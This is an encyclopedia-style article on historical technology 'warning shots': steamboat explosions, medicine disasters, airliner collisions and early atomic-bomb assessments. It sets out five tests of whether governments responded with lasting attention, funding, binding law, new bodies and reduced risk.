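# Historical warning shots in technology and security policy, and which ones produced real government action

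## What counts as a warning shot and as government action

In technology and security policy, a warning shot is an event or assessment that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. The phrase comes from the practice of firing to miss so that a ship or vehicle will stop. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use it often because many of them expect governments to act on those risks only after an AI system has done visible but limited damage. Such warnings are much older than AI. Congress passed its first law on exploding steamboat boilers in 1838, and governments have since received warnings about medicines, aircraft, atomic weapons, reactors, computer networks and pandemics. Some of these warnings changed what governments did, while others led only to a few weeks of headlines or had no effect.

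Writers disagree about what counts as a warning. Editors of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserve "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry more about later catastrophes. Almost no event in the history of technology meets that definition. The editors use "warning sign" for any event that raises such concern, however much or little harm it does. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists several related terms, including the "fire alarm", which makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable, and the "Sputnik moment", when a country realises that a competitor can do something it cannot.

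Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a fuller definition from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, which also requires that the event be fairly rare and that it cause harm, or suggest future harm, to a definable place or community. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention.

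The definition of a warning shot in the opening sentence is wider than most of these, since it requires neither harm nor publicity. One objection comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a comment that a reader reposted beneath Holly Elmore's essay *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. Because nothing terrible happened, an event that alarms one official can look to another like a minor fault that engineers have already patched. And if an event counts as a warning only once it has convinced people, then "warnings convince people" is true by definition and uninformative. We can avoid this circularity by classifying an event by what an informed observer could have inferred from it at the time, before looking at what any government did next. This is difficult because most accounts date from afterwards, but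 it allows a warning that everybody ignored to count.

### Four kinds of warning

The most familiar kind of warning shot is an accident that does harm. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef off Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. After an accident like that, the danger is clearly real, and people only have to prove that it could recur or that the next one could be worse.

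A near miss is an incident that came close to great harm but did little or none. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union approached nuclear war and then stepped back. Engineers use the term more narrowly. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a near miss as an almost complete chain of events that would have ended in an accident if one more event had occurred. It reserves the word "precursor" for an event within such a chain.

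According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American industrial hygienists' association AIHA, research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find a near miss reassuring than alarming. The researchers Robin Dillon-Merrill, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin distinguish "resilient" near misses, in which the safeguards worked, from "vulnerable" ones, in which only luck prevented the accident. The same incident can often be seen either way, so officials can choose the more reassuring interpretation.

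A rival's demonstration of a capability can be a warning shot even though nothing goes wrong. Americans worried in October 1957 because the Soviet Union had successfully launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

An assessment warning rests on analysis or intelligence rather than a public event. In August 1939, for example, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build a uranium bomb. Such a warning can arrive years before any disaster, but its reader has to trust the analyst, and it is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it is neither sudden nor public. Slow-building dangers also fit that definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that disease outbreaks usually reach policymakers as a growing case count, and conclude that even COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event.

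Some events fit more than one of the four kinds. AI Impacts rates the harm from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania as too small to measure, which makes the event a near miss, but it also counts as an accident because of the alarm it caused.

### Five tests of government action

"The government acted" can mean anything from a speech to a treaty. Five questions make the claim checkable.

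1. Did attention last a year? The evidence is a count of mentions in the legislative record and a major newspaper, quarter by quarter. Attention lasted if the count a year later still stands above its level before the event. DeLeo and colleagues built counts of this sort for five diseases from 1995 to 2020, using the New York Times and the Congressional Record, the running record of statements on the floor of the US Congress.
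2. Did the legislature appropriate new money? The evidence is the budget line in the years before and after, with allowance for inflation and for growth that officials had already planned. Announcements do not count. In the United States neither does an authorisation, which permits a programme without funding it.
3. Did it make binding law? What matters is the date of the law and its force. A statute, regulation or treaty passes if it creates duties that somebody can enforce. Declarations, voluntary codes and action plans fail.
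4. Did it create a lasting body? The check is whether that body, or a successor with the same powers, still exists. A commission that reports and disbands does not pass.
5. Did the risk fall? This needs a measure of the danger itself, such as deaths per million journeys or oil spilled per tonne shipped.

A case can pass some of these tests and fail others. School shootings in the United States easily pass the attention test, yet DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom lead to policy change. On such a divisive issue, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. Attention also tends to fade. In 1972, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which sudden alarm gives way to declining interest as people learn what the solutions would cost. A year is a reasonable bar because it is long enough for some of that decline to set in and for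 an issue to go through one annual budget.

A government response can pass the money and law tests even if no one learned anything from the event. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters only send extra funds to existing institutions, without a close look at whether the existing policy works. The risk test therefore has to be separate from the other four.

It is also the test that most often gives no answer. For common accidents, researchers can track the rate over time. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics have never happened, so they have no rate to track. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as the number of warheads on alert or of laboratories working with a pathogen, and people dispute how well these reflect the danger. In some cases the right entry is "unknown".

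### Restraint and acceleration

The money, law and body tests measure how much a government did, but not whether it restrained the dangerous activity or accelerated it, which can matter more. A restraint response limits or controls the activity through measures such as licences, inspection regimes, bans or treaty ceilings. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the Exxon Valdez spill, phased in double hulls for tankers and barred some tankers from the waters where the ship had run aground. An acceleration response speeds up the technology, usually to match a rival. A crash weapons programme, for example, can pass four of the five tests by a wide margin.

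The response to the anthrax letters of 2001 shows how large spending can leave it unclear whether a danger has been reduced. Federal agencies paid for many new high-containment laboratories, sealed facilities for handling dangerous pathogens, to develop medical countermeasures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that several agencies had decided to build these laboratories over several budget cycles, each based on its own view of what it needed (GAO 2009). More than seven years after the attacks, the auditors could find no projection of need based on a government-wide strategy. In a later report, GAO added that no single agency was responsible for assessing overall needs, and that the lack of national standards for designing, building and running the laboratories had increased risk.

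This doesn't prove that the country ended up less safe. The laboratories existed to produce vaccines and treatments, and GAO assessed oversight without estimating the net danger. But each new laboratory is also another place where a pathogen could escape or be stolen by a worker. Judging the episode by spending alone would make it look like a great success and ignore that risk.

Acceleration is not always a mistake. If the warning is that a hostile state may get a weapon first, building the weapon faster addresses that danger but creates another. So the risk test has to specify which risk it covers. The distinction matters a good deal to people who hope that AI incidents will slow AI development. The 2026 essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists "backlash", meaning hostility to further development, as one of its conditions for a successful warning.

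### Two traps in reading the record

Historians, activists and officials tend to retell the warnings that led to action. Suppose that 100 warnings produced 10 government responses, and that historians wrote about nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. A reader of these histories would find 18 cases and a success rate of 50 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. Published lists of cases show signs of this bias. The AI Impacts compilation was meant to collect events whose aftermath shaped an industry's rules for decades, and ten of its 12 entries record some resulting change in policy or practice. The two exceptions are extreme weather and the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Such a list is useful for studying how warnings work, but not for estimating how often they do.

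A second bias works in the opposite direction. After a catastrophe, investigators look for warnings that people ignored, and they nearly always find some. Gwern argues that people ignored them because nothing bad followed at the time, so they concluded that the danger was overblown. Both kinds of history leave out the ignored warnings that no disaster ever followed. Officials receive many of these, which helps explain their caution about the next warning.

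The other trap is to credit a warning with action that was already on its way. Each case therefore needs a counterfactual, an account of what would probably have happened without the warning. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the stagnation of American nuclear power. They also report, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, that American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978, the year before the accident, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

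A check like this limits how much one can credit to an event but does not measure the event's effect. Better estimates come from comparing the trend before and after the event, and from looking at countries that faced the same conditions without it. The anthrax case needs the same care, because GAO's later report dates the start of the laboratory boom to the 1990s and describes the 2001 attack as speeding it up. In most cases, the realistic possibilities are that the warning brought action forward by some years or made a weak measure stronger, and the evidence rarely settles by how much.

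### Policy windows

The most widely used account of why some warnings lead to action comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains Kingdon's account as three processes that run more or less independently. Problems rise and fall in public attention. Proposals circulate for years among researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups, who revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. Politics shifts with elections, changes of government and swings in the national mood. Kingdon rejected the view that policy is made in a fixed sequence, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options and politicians choose the best one.

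A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts within days or weeks while a serious proposal takes years to prepare, so a proposal usually has to exist before the event that makes people want it. Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution is available.

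Someone also has to connect the warning shot to a proposal. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that keeps a proposal ready and pushes it when a window opens. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates visible entrepreneurs, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Many policy entrepreneurs wrote their proposal for a different problem and are waiting for an event to attach it to.

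Kingdon's account implies that an event can matter even when action was "already under way". If a bill was moving towards passage before the event, that is evidence that the event mattered little, but if the bill had been stuck for years, the event may have been what got it moving. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock. The earlier history of the legislation explains why the spill could lead to action so quickly.

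The model's weakness is that it is easy to apply in hindsight. Once a law has passed, anyone can find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that preceded it. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, quotes a 2016 review which found that scholars who apply the framework use the same terms but do not always define them the same way. It is fairer to apply Kingdon's model to the situation on the day of the warning, by checking whether a written proposal existed, who was pushing it, and whether the people in office had any reason to want it.

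## Boilers, medicines and aircraft, 1838 to 1962

Five of the safety laws that the US Congress passed between 1838 and 1962 came within a year of a disaster or of the public learning about one. Two dealt with steamboats, two with medicines and one with aircraft. In each case somebody had written a proposal beforehand. Congress used more of some proposals than others, and the steamboat Acts show how much that could matter.

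### Steamboats

In 1824 a boiler on the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a bill on boiler explosions died in the House of Representatives. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60. The House then ordered an inquiry, and the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that historians consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

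The experimenters blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, and they showed that a boiler could burst violently without any sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 the Institute sent Congress its findings with a draft bill of 20 sections. The draft specified the permitted metals and the thickness of the plates, and it required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water at well above its working pressure to see whether it holds.

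Congress did not act on the report. The Senate passed a bill in early 1838 at the urging of President Van Buren, but the House acted only after 25 April, when all four boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The first Steamboat Act became law on 7 July. According to Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), the act left out almost all of the Institute's technical suggestions.

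Under the 1838 Act, federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to certify that a boiler was "fit for use", a term the Act did not define. The owner paid the inspector five dollars per certificate, so inspectors competed for business and a captain could pick the most lenient one along his route. Otherwise the law relied on punishment after accidents. Officers whose negligence killed someone faced a manslaughter charge, but juries were reluctant to convict. In the Act's first ten years, federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine convictions, and six of the nine people convicted later escaped all or part of the penalty. One of the Act's few technical rules required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which may have set off explosions.

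The Commissioner of Patents reported most of this to the Senate in 1848, but Congress took four more years to act. In the eight months before it did, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. On 28 July 1852 the Henry Clay, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing a rival down the Hudson, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed the second Steamboat Act, a law of 43 sections, only 33 days later. But the act's technical provisions had been in the Institute's draft since 1836, and a Senate committee had recommended many of them in 1840.

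The 1852 Act required a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times working pressure, and a second safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it. It also replaced the fee-seeking inspectors with salaried ones, some for hulls and others for boilers. These inspectors licensed every pilot and engineer on a passenger steamer and could revoke the licence. A board of nine supervising inspectors oversaw them and could make rules. Inspectors in one district could not waive a repair ordered by inspectors in another.

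Mashaw thinks these administrative changes made the difference. Congress had halved the test pressure the Institute recommended, for no apparent scientific reason, and the Act was technically cruder than French rules of 1823. But the board could fill the gaps, and it adopted its first rules for pilots within a week of its first meeting. By March 1853 inspectors in Cincinnati had suspended the licences of pilots who collided after failing to sound their bells and whistles regularly in fog.

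The Treasury reported in 1857 that 1,571 people had died in steamboat accidents in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. The comparison overstates the fall in deaths, because the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure as a rough correction still leaves a fall of about 60 per cent, even though traffic grew during the period.

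Langlois and colleagues tried to determine whether the Act caused the fall by comparing the number of boiler explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. Their yearly figures average 0.054 explosions per million person-miles for 1825 to 1830 and 0.008 for 1848 to 1852, so most of the improvement came before any effective regulation, as builders adopted better pumps, gauges and materials. The researchers found a measurable effect from the 1852 Act but not from the 1838 Act. The effect disappeared when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the law's start date, which is consistent with the 1852 Act having caused it.

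They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the 1852 Act. The projection gave 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853 and 0.0037 in 1860, while the actual rate was 0.0022 in both years. If the projection is sound, the Act mostly brought forward by some years an improvement that would have come anyway, although many people would have died in the meantime without it. The Act did less about other dangers. In 1860, Scientific American counted 487 deaths on steamers, 308 of them from collisions.

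### Medicines

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the US government could act against a medicine with a false label but not against a dangerous one with an honest label. Reformers introduced a replacement bill in 1933. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) campaigned for it with an exhibit of products that the old law allowed, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a "tonic" containing radium. A reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but the bill had stalled.

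In the summer of 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, since no law required that. It sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 105 (71 adults and 34 children), and USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* puts them at 107.

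The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search for Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It had the power to seize the drug only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no such power.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports of deaths. FDA's *Part II* credits the outcry with both pushing the bill through Congress and changing its drug provisions. Manufacturers now had to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress would probably have replaced the 1906 Act within a few years anyway, because little remained in dispute. But Congress added the safety check before sale in response to the deaths, and that was the part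 of the new Act that mattered most in 1960.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. That account can leave out the people who prepared for the crisis. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason Foundation's critical review of a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, stresses how FDA officials worked to exploit opportunities to extend their influence. The agency acted as a policy entrepreneur in 1937, when its commissioner used the elixir to argue publicly for a bill he was already promoting.

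Thalidomide was a German sedative sold in 46 countries, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the FDA, reviewed the application. She noticed German reports of harm to patients and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Under the 1938 Act an application took effect automatically if the agency did not reject it in time, so to delay approval Kelsey had to keep finding the company's answers inadequate. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz publicly linked the drug to severe malformations in newborns, and by March 1962 many countries had banned it.

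Doctors attributed malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide to thalidomide. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States. The American cases came from a different gap in the law. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company gave 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors for loosely supervised trials while its application was pending. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant.

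For the United States, thalidomide was closer to a near miss than to a catastrophe. Ballentine credits the safety check in the 1938 Act with saving the country. The paediatric cardiologist Helen Taussig, who publicised the disaster in America, was convinced that the US system would have let the drug through if not for one stubborn reviewer. Both views are partly right, since the law gave Kelsey the power to say no but did not ensure that another reviewer would have used it.

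Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for some time, and his original grounds for reform were prices and monopoly, according to The Clinical Times' *Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments*. His 1961 bill would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors, but the Senate Judiciary Committee removed that provision. By July 1962 the bill was losing momentum, and Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October 1962.

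Those months turned a weakened bill about the drug market into a law about testing. The measures on patents did not return. Under the new law:

- A company had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe.
- The FDA had to approve a drug actively, so silence no longer counted as consent.
- A company had to give the agency a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, and then report what it found.
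- Doctors running trials had to keep records of who received the drug, and had to obtain patients' consent unless they judged this impractical or against the patient's interests.

The rules on trials address what went wrong in America in 1960 and 1961, but the rule on efficacy does not, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kefauver had wanted proof of efficacy before anyone in Congress had heard of the drug, partly because he thought patients were paying high prices for medicines that did not work. The thalidomide disaster clearly helped pass a proposal written for another problem, as expected under Kingdon's model.

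Critics have attacked the efficacy rule ever since. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that patients had lost more from missing and delayed drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Other critics pointed to medicines that reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, and argued that patients should be free to take any safe drug.

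A good part of the fall in approvals may have been in ineffective drugs. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Approvals had also begun to decline in the late 1950s, before the 1962 law. Research productivity in the drug industry fell in Britain too during the 1960s, though the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that it fell roughly twice as far in the United States. The law probably caused some of the decline, and some of the drugs lost as a result were probably ineffective. The number of useful drugs lost is still unclear, because nobody can count medicines that companies never developed.

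### Aircraft

On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots had to see and avoid other aircraft and no controller was responsible for keeping them apart.

A study group had warned the Eisenhower administration in December 1955 that the airspace was becoming dangerously crowded, and in February 1956 the president had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan a modern system. After the collision, Congress voted more money for radar and controllers. Curtis recommended a single independent aviation agency in May 1957, and Congress set up a temporary board that August to begin the work.

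The permanent law came only after two more collisions. In April and May 1958 military jets struck airliners near Las Vegas and over Maryland, killing about 60 people. The day after the Maryland collision, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent agency, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958. The new Federal Aviation Agency took over air traffic control and wrote the safety rules, and it had authority over both military and civilian use of the airspace.

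Some reform would have come without the Grand Canyon collision, because planning had already begun. That collision and the two that followed in 1958 probably explain why reform came quickly and why Congress was willing to take airspace away from the military, which had long guarded it. Even after the law passed, a United jet and a TWA airliner collided over New York City in December 1960, killing 134 people.

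### The five tests

The table applies the five tests to each law. The judgements about attention are based on later bills, petitions and newspaper coverage, because the quarterly counts the test requires were not available for these cases.

| Law | Attention for a year | New money | Binding law | Lasting body | Risk fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | Yes, renewed by each explosion | No, owners paid the inspectors | Yes, but weakly enforced | No | No measurable effect |
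| Steamboat Act, 1852 | Yes | Yes, for salaries | Yes | Yes, the Coast Guard now has its duties | Yes, faster than the earlier trend |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No new body, but the FDA gained powers | Probably |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Probably | Unclear | Yes | No new body, but the FDA gained powers | Yes for drug trials, disputed for health overall |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, now the Federal Aviation Administration | Not at once |

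All five were restraint responses and produced binding law, so on that test alone the 1838 Act looks as good as the others. The drug laws fail the test of creating a lasting body only because a suitable one already existed, so that failure is weak evidence against them.

Even a drafted proposal and a terrible accident did not always make Congress act promptly. From 1853 the steamboat inspectors asked Congress to extend the law to vessels it exempted, and in 1856 they drafted 28 sections of amendments. Congress passed none of them before the Civil War. On 27 April 1865 a boiler exploded on the Sultana, which was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers freed from Confederate prison camps. It was the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) gives a death toll of more than 1,700 and describes a badly patched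 boiler, gross overloading and corrupt contracting. Lincoln had died 12 days earlier, and the newspapers were full of the assassination. Congress did not tighten the law until February 1871, nearly six years after the explosion.

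## Warnings about the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

The American laws on boilers, medicines and aircraft all followed public deaths, but the first warnings about the atomic bomb were assessment warnings, which rested on physics and reached only a few people. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a uranium nucleus could split in two when a neutron struck it. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Within weeks physicists in several countries saw that this might make a bomb possible.

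### Einstein's letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States in 1938, feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. In the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future but that extremely powerful bombs were only "conceivable". He thought a boat could carry one into a port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium. He gave no weight, cost or date for the bomb.

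Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on 11 October. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but agreed over breakfast the next morning that the government should look into the matter. He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000.

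The early government funding for chain-reaction research was partly an accident. Leo Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) that the physicists had wanted official recognition to help them raise private money, and that government funds came up through "a comedy of errors". By his account, nobody in the United States ran a chain-reaction experiment between June 1939 and April 1940. Later in 1940, the chairman of the government's uranium committee dissolved its panel of technical advisers at their first meeting. The panel was discussing spending about half a million dollars, and several members, including Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, were foreigners or recent citizens. The chairman feared a congressional investigation if the government spent the money on their advice and the chain reaction failed. Szilard thought this delayed the work by another six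 months.

American spending on uranium research stayed low from 1939 to late 1941. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth (August 1945), lists 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total by November 1941. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars by then. Officials had not received a clear warning about a bomb. Enrico Fermi saw little likelihood of one in 1939, and most American work was aimed at a reactor that might drive a ship.

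### A bomb small enough to drop

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls had published a formula for this in the autumn of 1939 but had put no numbers into it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Early in 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235, the light form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

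In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they can split anything. In a larger one, enough of them hit nuclei to keep the reaction growing. The critical mass is the amount at which neutron gains and losses balance. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* assumed that each fission released 2.3 neutrons and that nearly every collision caused another fission. On those assumptions, the critical radius is 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The memorandum put that distance at 2.6 centimetres, which gave a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres and a critical mass of about 600 grams.

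They also explained why earlier designs would have failed. Those designs slowed the neutrons down, so the reaction would take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow much. By then the uranium would have blown itself apart with little more force than ordinary explosives. Fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would multiply in about four billionths of a second, quickly enough to release much more energy before the metal expanded.

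The physics in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum was sound, according to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), but its critical mass of 600 grams was far too low. The modern figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. The mistake may well have made the warning more effective, because separating a pound of uranium-235 sounded practical in 1940, while separating a hundred times as much might not have.

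Frisch and Peierls added a plain-language summary for officials. They wrote that no shelter would be effective on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. They therefore argued that Britain should start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They described the cost only as "certainly not prohibitive".

The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941), but by July 1941 they expected about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month. Engineers at two large firms thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and a modern bomber could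 carry the weapon. The committee asked for the work to be given the highest priority.

### Vannevar Bush and the war

The British estimates mattered in Washington because Vannevar Bush took them to the president. Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, had persuaded Roosevelt in June 1940 to create a committee for defence research with himself as chairman. France was about to fall, and the meeting took less than ten minutes. The new committee took over the Uranium Committee. A year later Bush became director of a larger office that reported directly to Roosevelt.

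Bush did not advocate building the bomb at first. He wanted research that would help in a war the United States might soon join, and two National Academy of Sciences reviews in May and July 1941 disappointed him because the reviewers could promise no immediate military application and expected no bomb before 1945. Days after the July review, Bush received a draft of the MAUD report. On 9 October he presented its findings to Roosevelt, along with estimates of cost and time, and warned that much was uncertain. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but to get his permission before starting production.

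A third review, by a National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee, then supported the British case. The committee had not seen the MAUD report, so Smyth treats the two as independent assessments. The committee warned on 6 November that fission bombs might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. It estimated the critical mass at between two and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating the uranium at $50 million to $100 million.

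The report and the war may each explain part of the change. The timing suggests that the report mattered, since Bush saw Roosevelt two months before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor, and the reorganised project was announced at a meeting just before the attack. The argument for the war is that Bush would have had neither his office nor his access to Roosevelt without the German victories of 1940 and 1941, and that Roosevelt approved production only in January 1942. By that spring, Gosling writes, the programme had "plenty of money, but too little time". An official estimate from late 1942, released by the National Security Archive, put the total at about $400 million, but the final cost was about $2 billion.

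Without the MAUD report, the United States would probably still have studied the bomb once it was at war with Germany. But Bush had received two discouraging reviews and had many other uses for physicists, so the project would have started later and might well have produced a bomb too late for the war, which ended within weeks of the first test in July 1945. The comparison with Einstein's letter is imperfect because physicists had learned a good deal in the two years between the letter and the report, including that uranium-235 was the form that slow neutrons split.

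Szilard, Bush and others were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they overestimated the threat of a German one. The German project had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond the laboratory, though the Allies did not learn this until a scientific intelligence mission reached Europe late in the war. Meanwhile, Soviet agents, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on secrets from the Allied project, which helped the Soviet Union become a nuclear rival.

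### Hiroshima and the attempt at international control

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed about 70,000 people at once and about 140,000 by the end of the year, according to Gosling. For people elsewhere, it was also a warning of a larger danger, a war between countries that each had many such bombs. The bombing closely fits the definition of a focusing event because officials and the public, except for the few who knew the secret, learned of the weapon on the same day, when President Truman announced it.

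Some insiders had given the same warning earlier, without effect. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to raise the subject with other nations, but the two leaders rejected the idea that September. The same month, Bush and his colleague James Conant advised the War Department that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only an international agreement could prevent a dangerous arms race.

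Congress passed a law on domestic control of atomic energy within a year. Officials had drafted a bill in July 1945, before the public knew of the bomb, but scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against the bill's strong military role and its penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute in December, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the weapons and a monopoly over nuclear research and production, but it did not limit how many weapons the country could build.

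Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on international control under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Five consultants did most of the work. The public administrator David Lilienthal led them, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, guided them on physics. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or run the facilities, materials and processes needed to make weapons, so that control would not depend mainly on inspectors catching governments cheating. The consultants left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

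Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch added terms that the consultants had left out, proposing that violators face certain punishment and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to block it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each one following a further step in international control. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first, enforcement measures afterwards, and the veto intact. Neither side changed its position, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July while the talks were going on. On 30 December the UN commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan,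 10-0*). Gromyko could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

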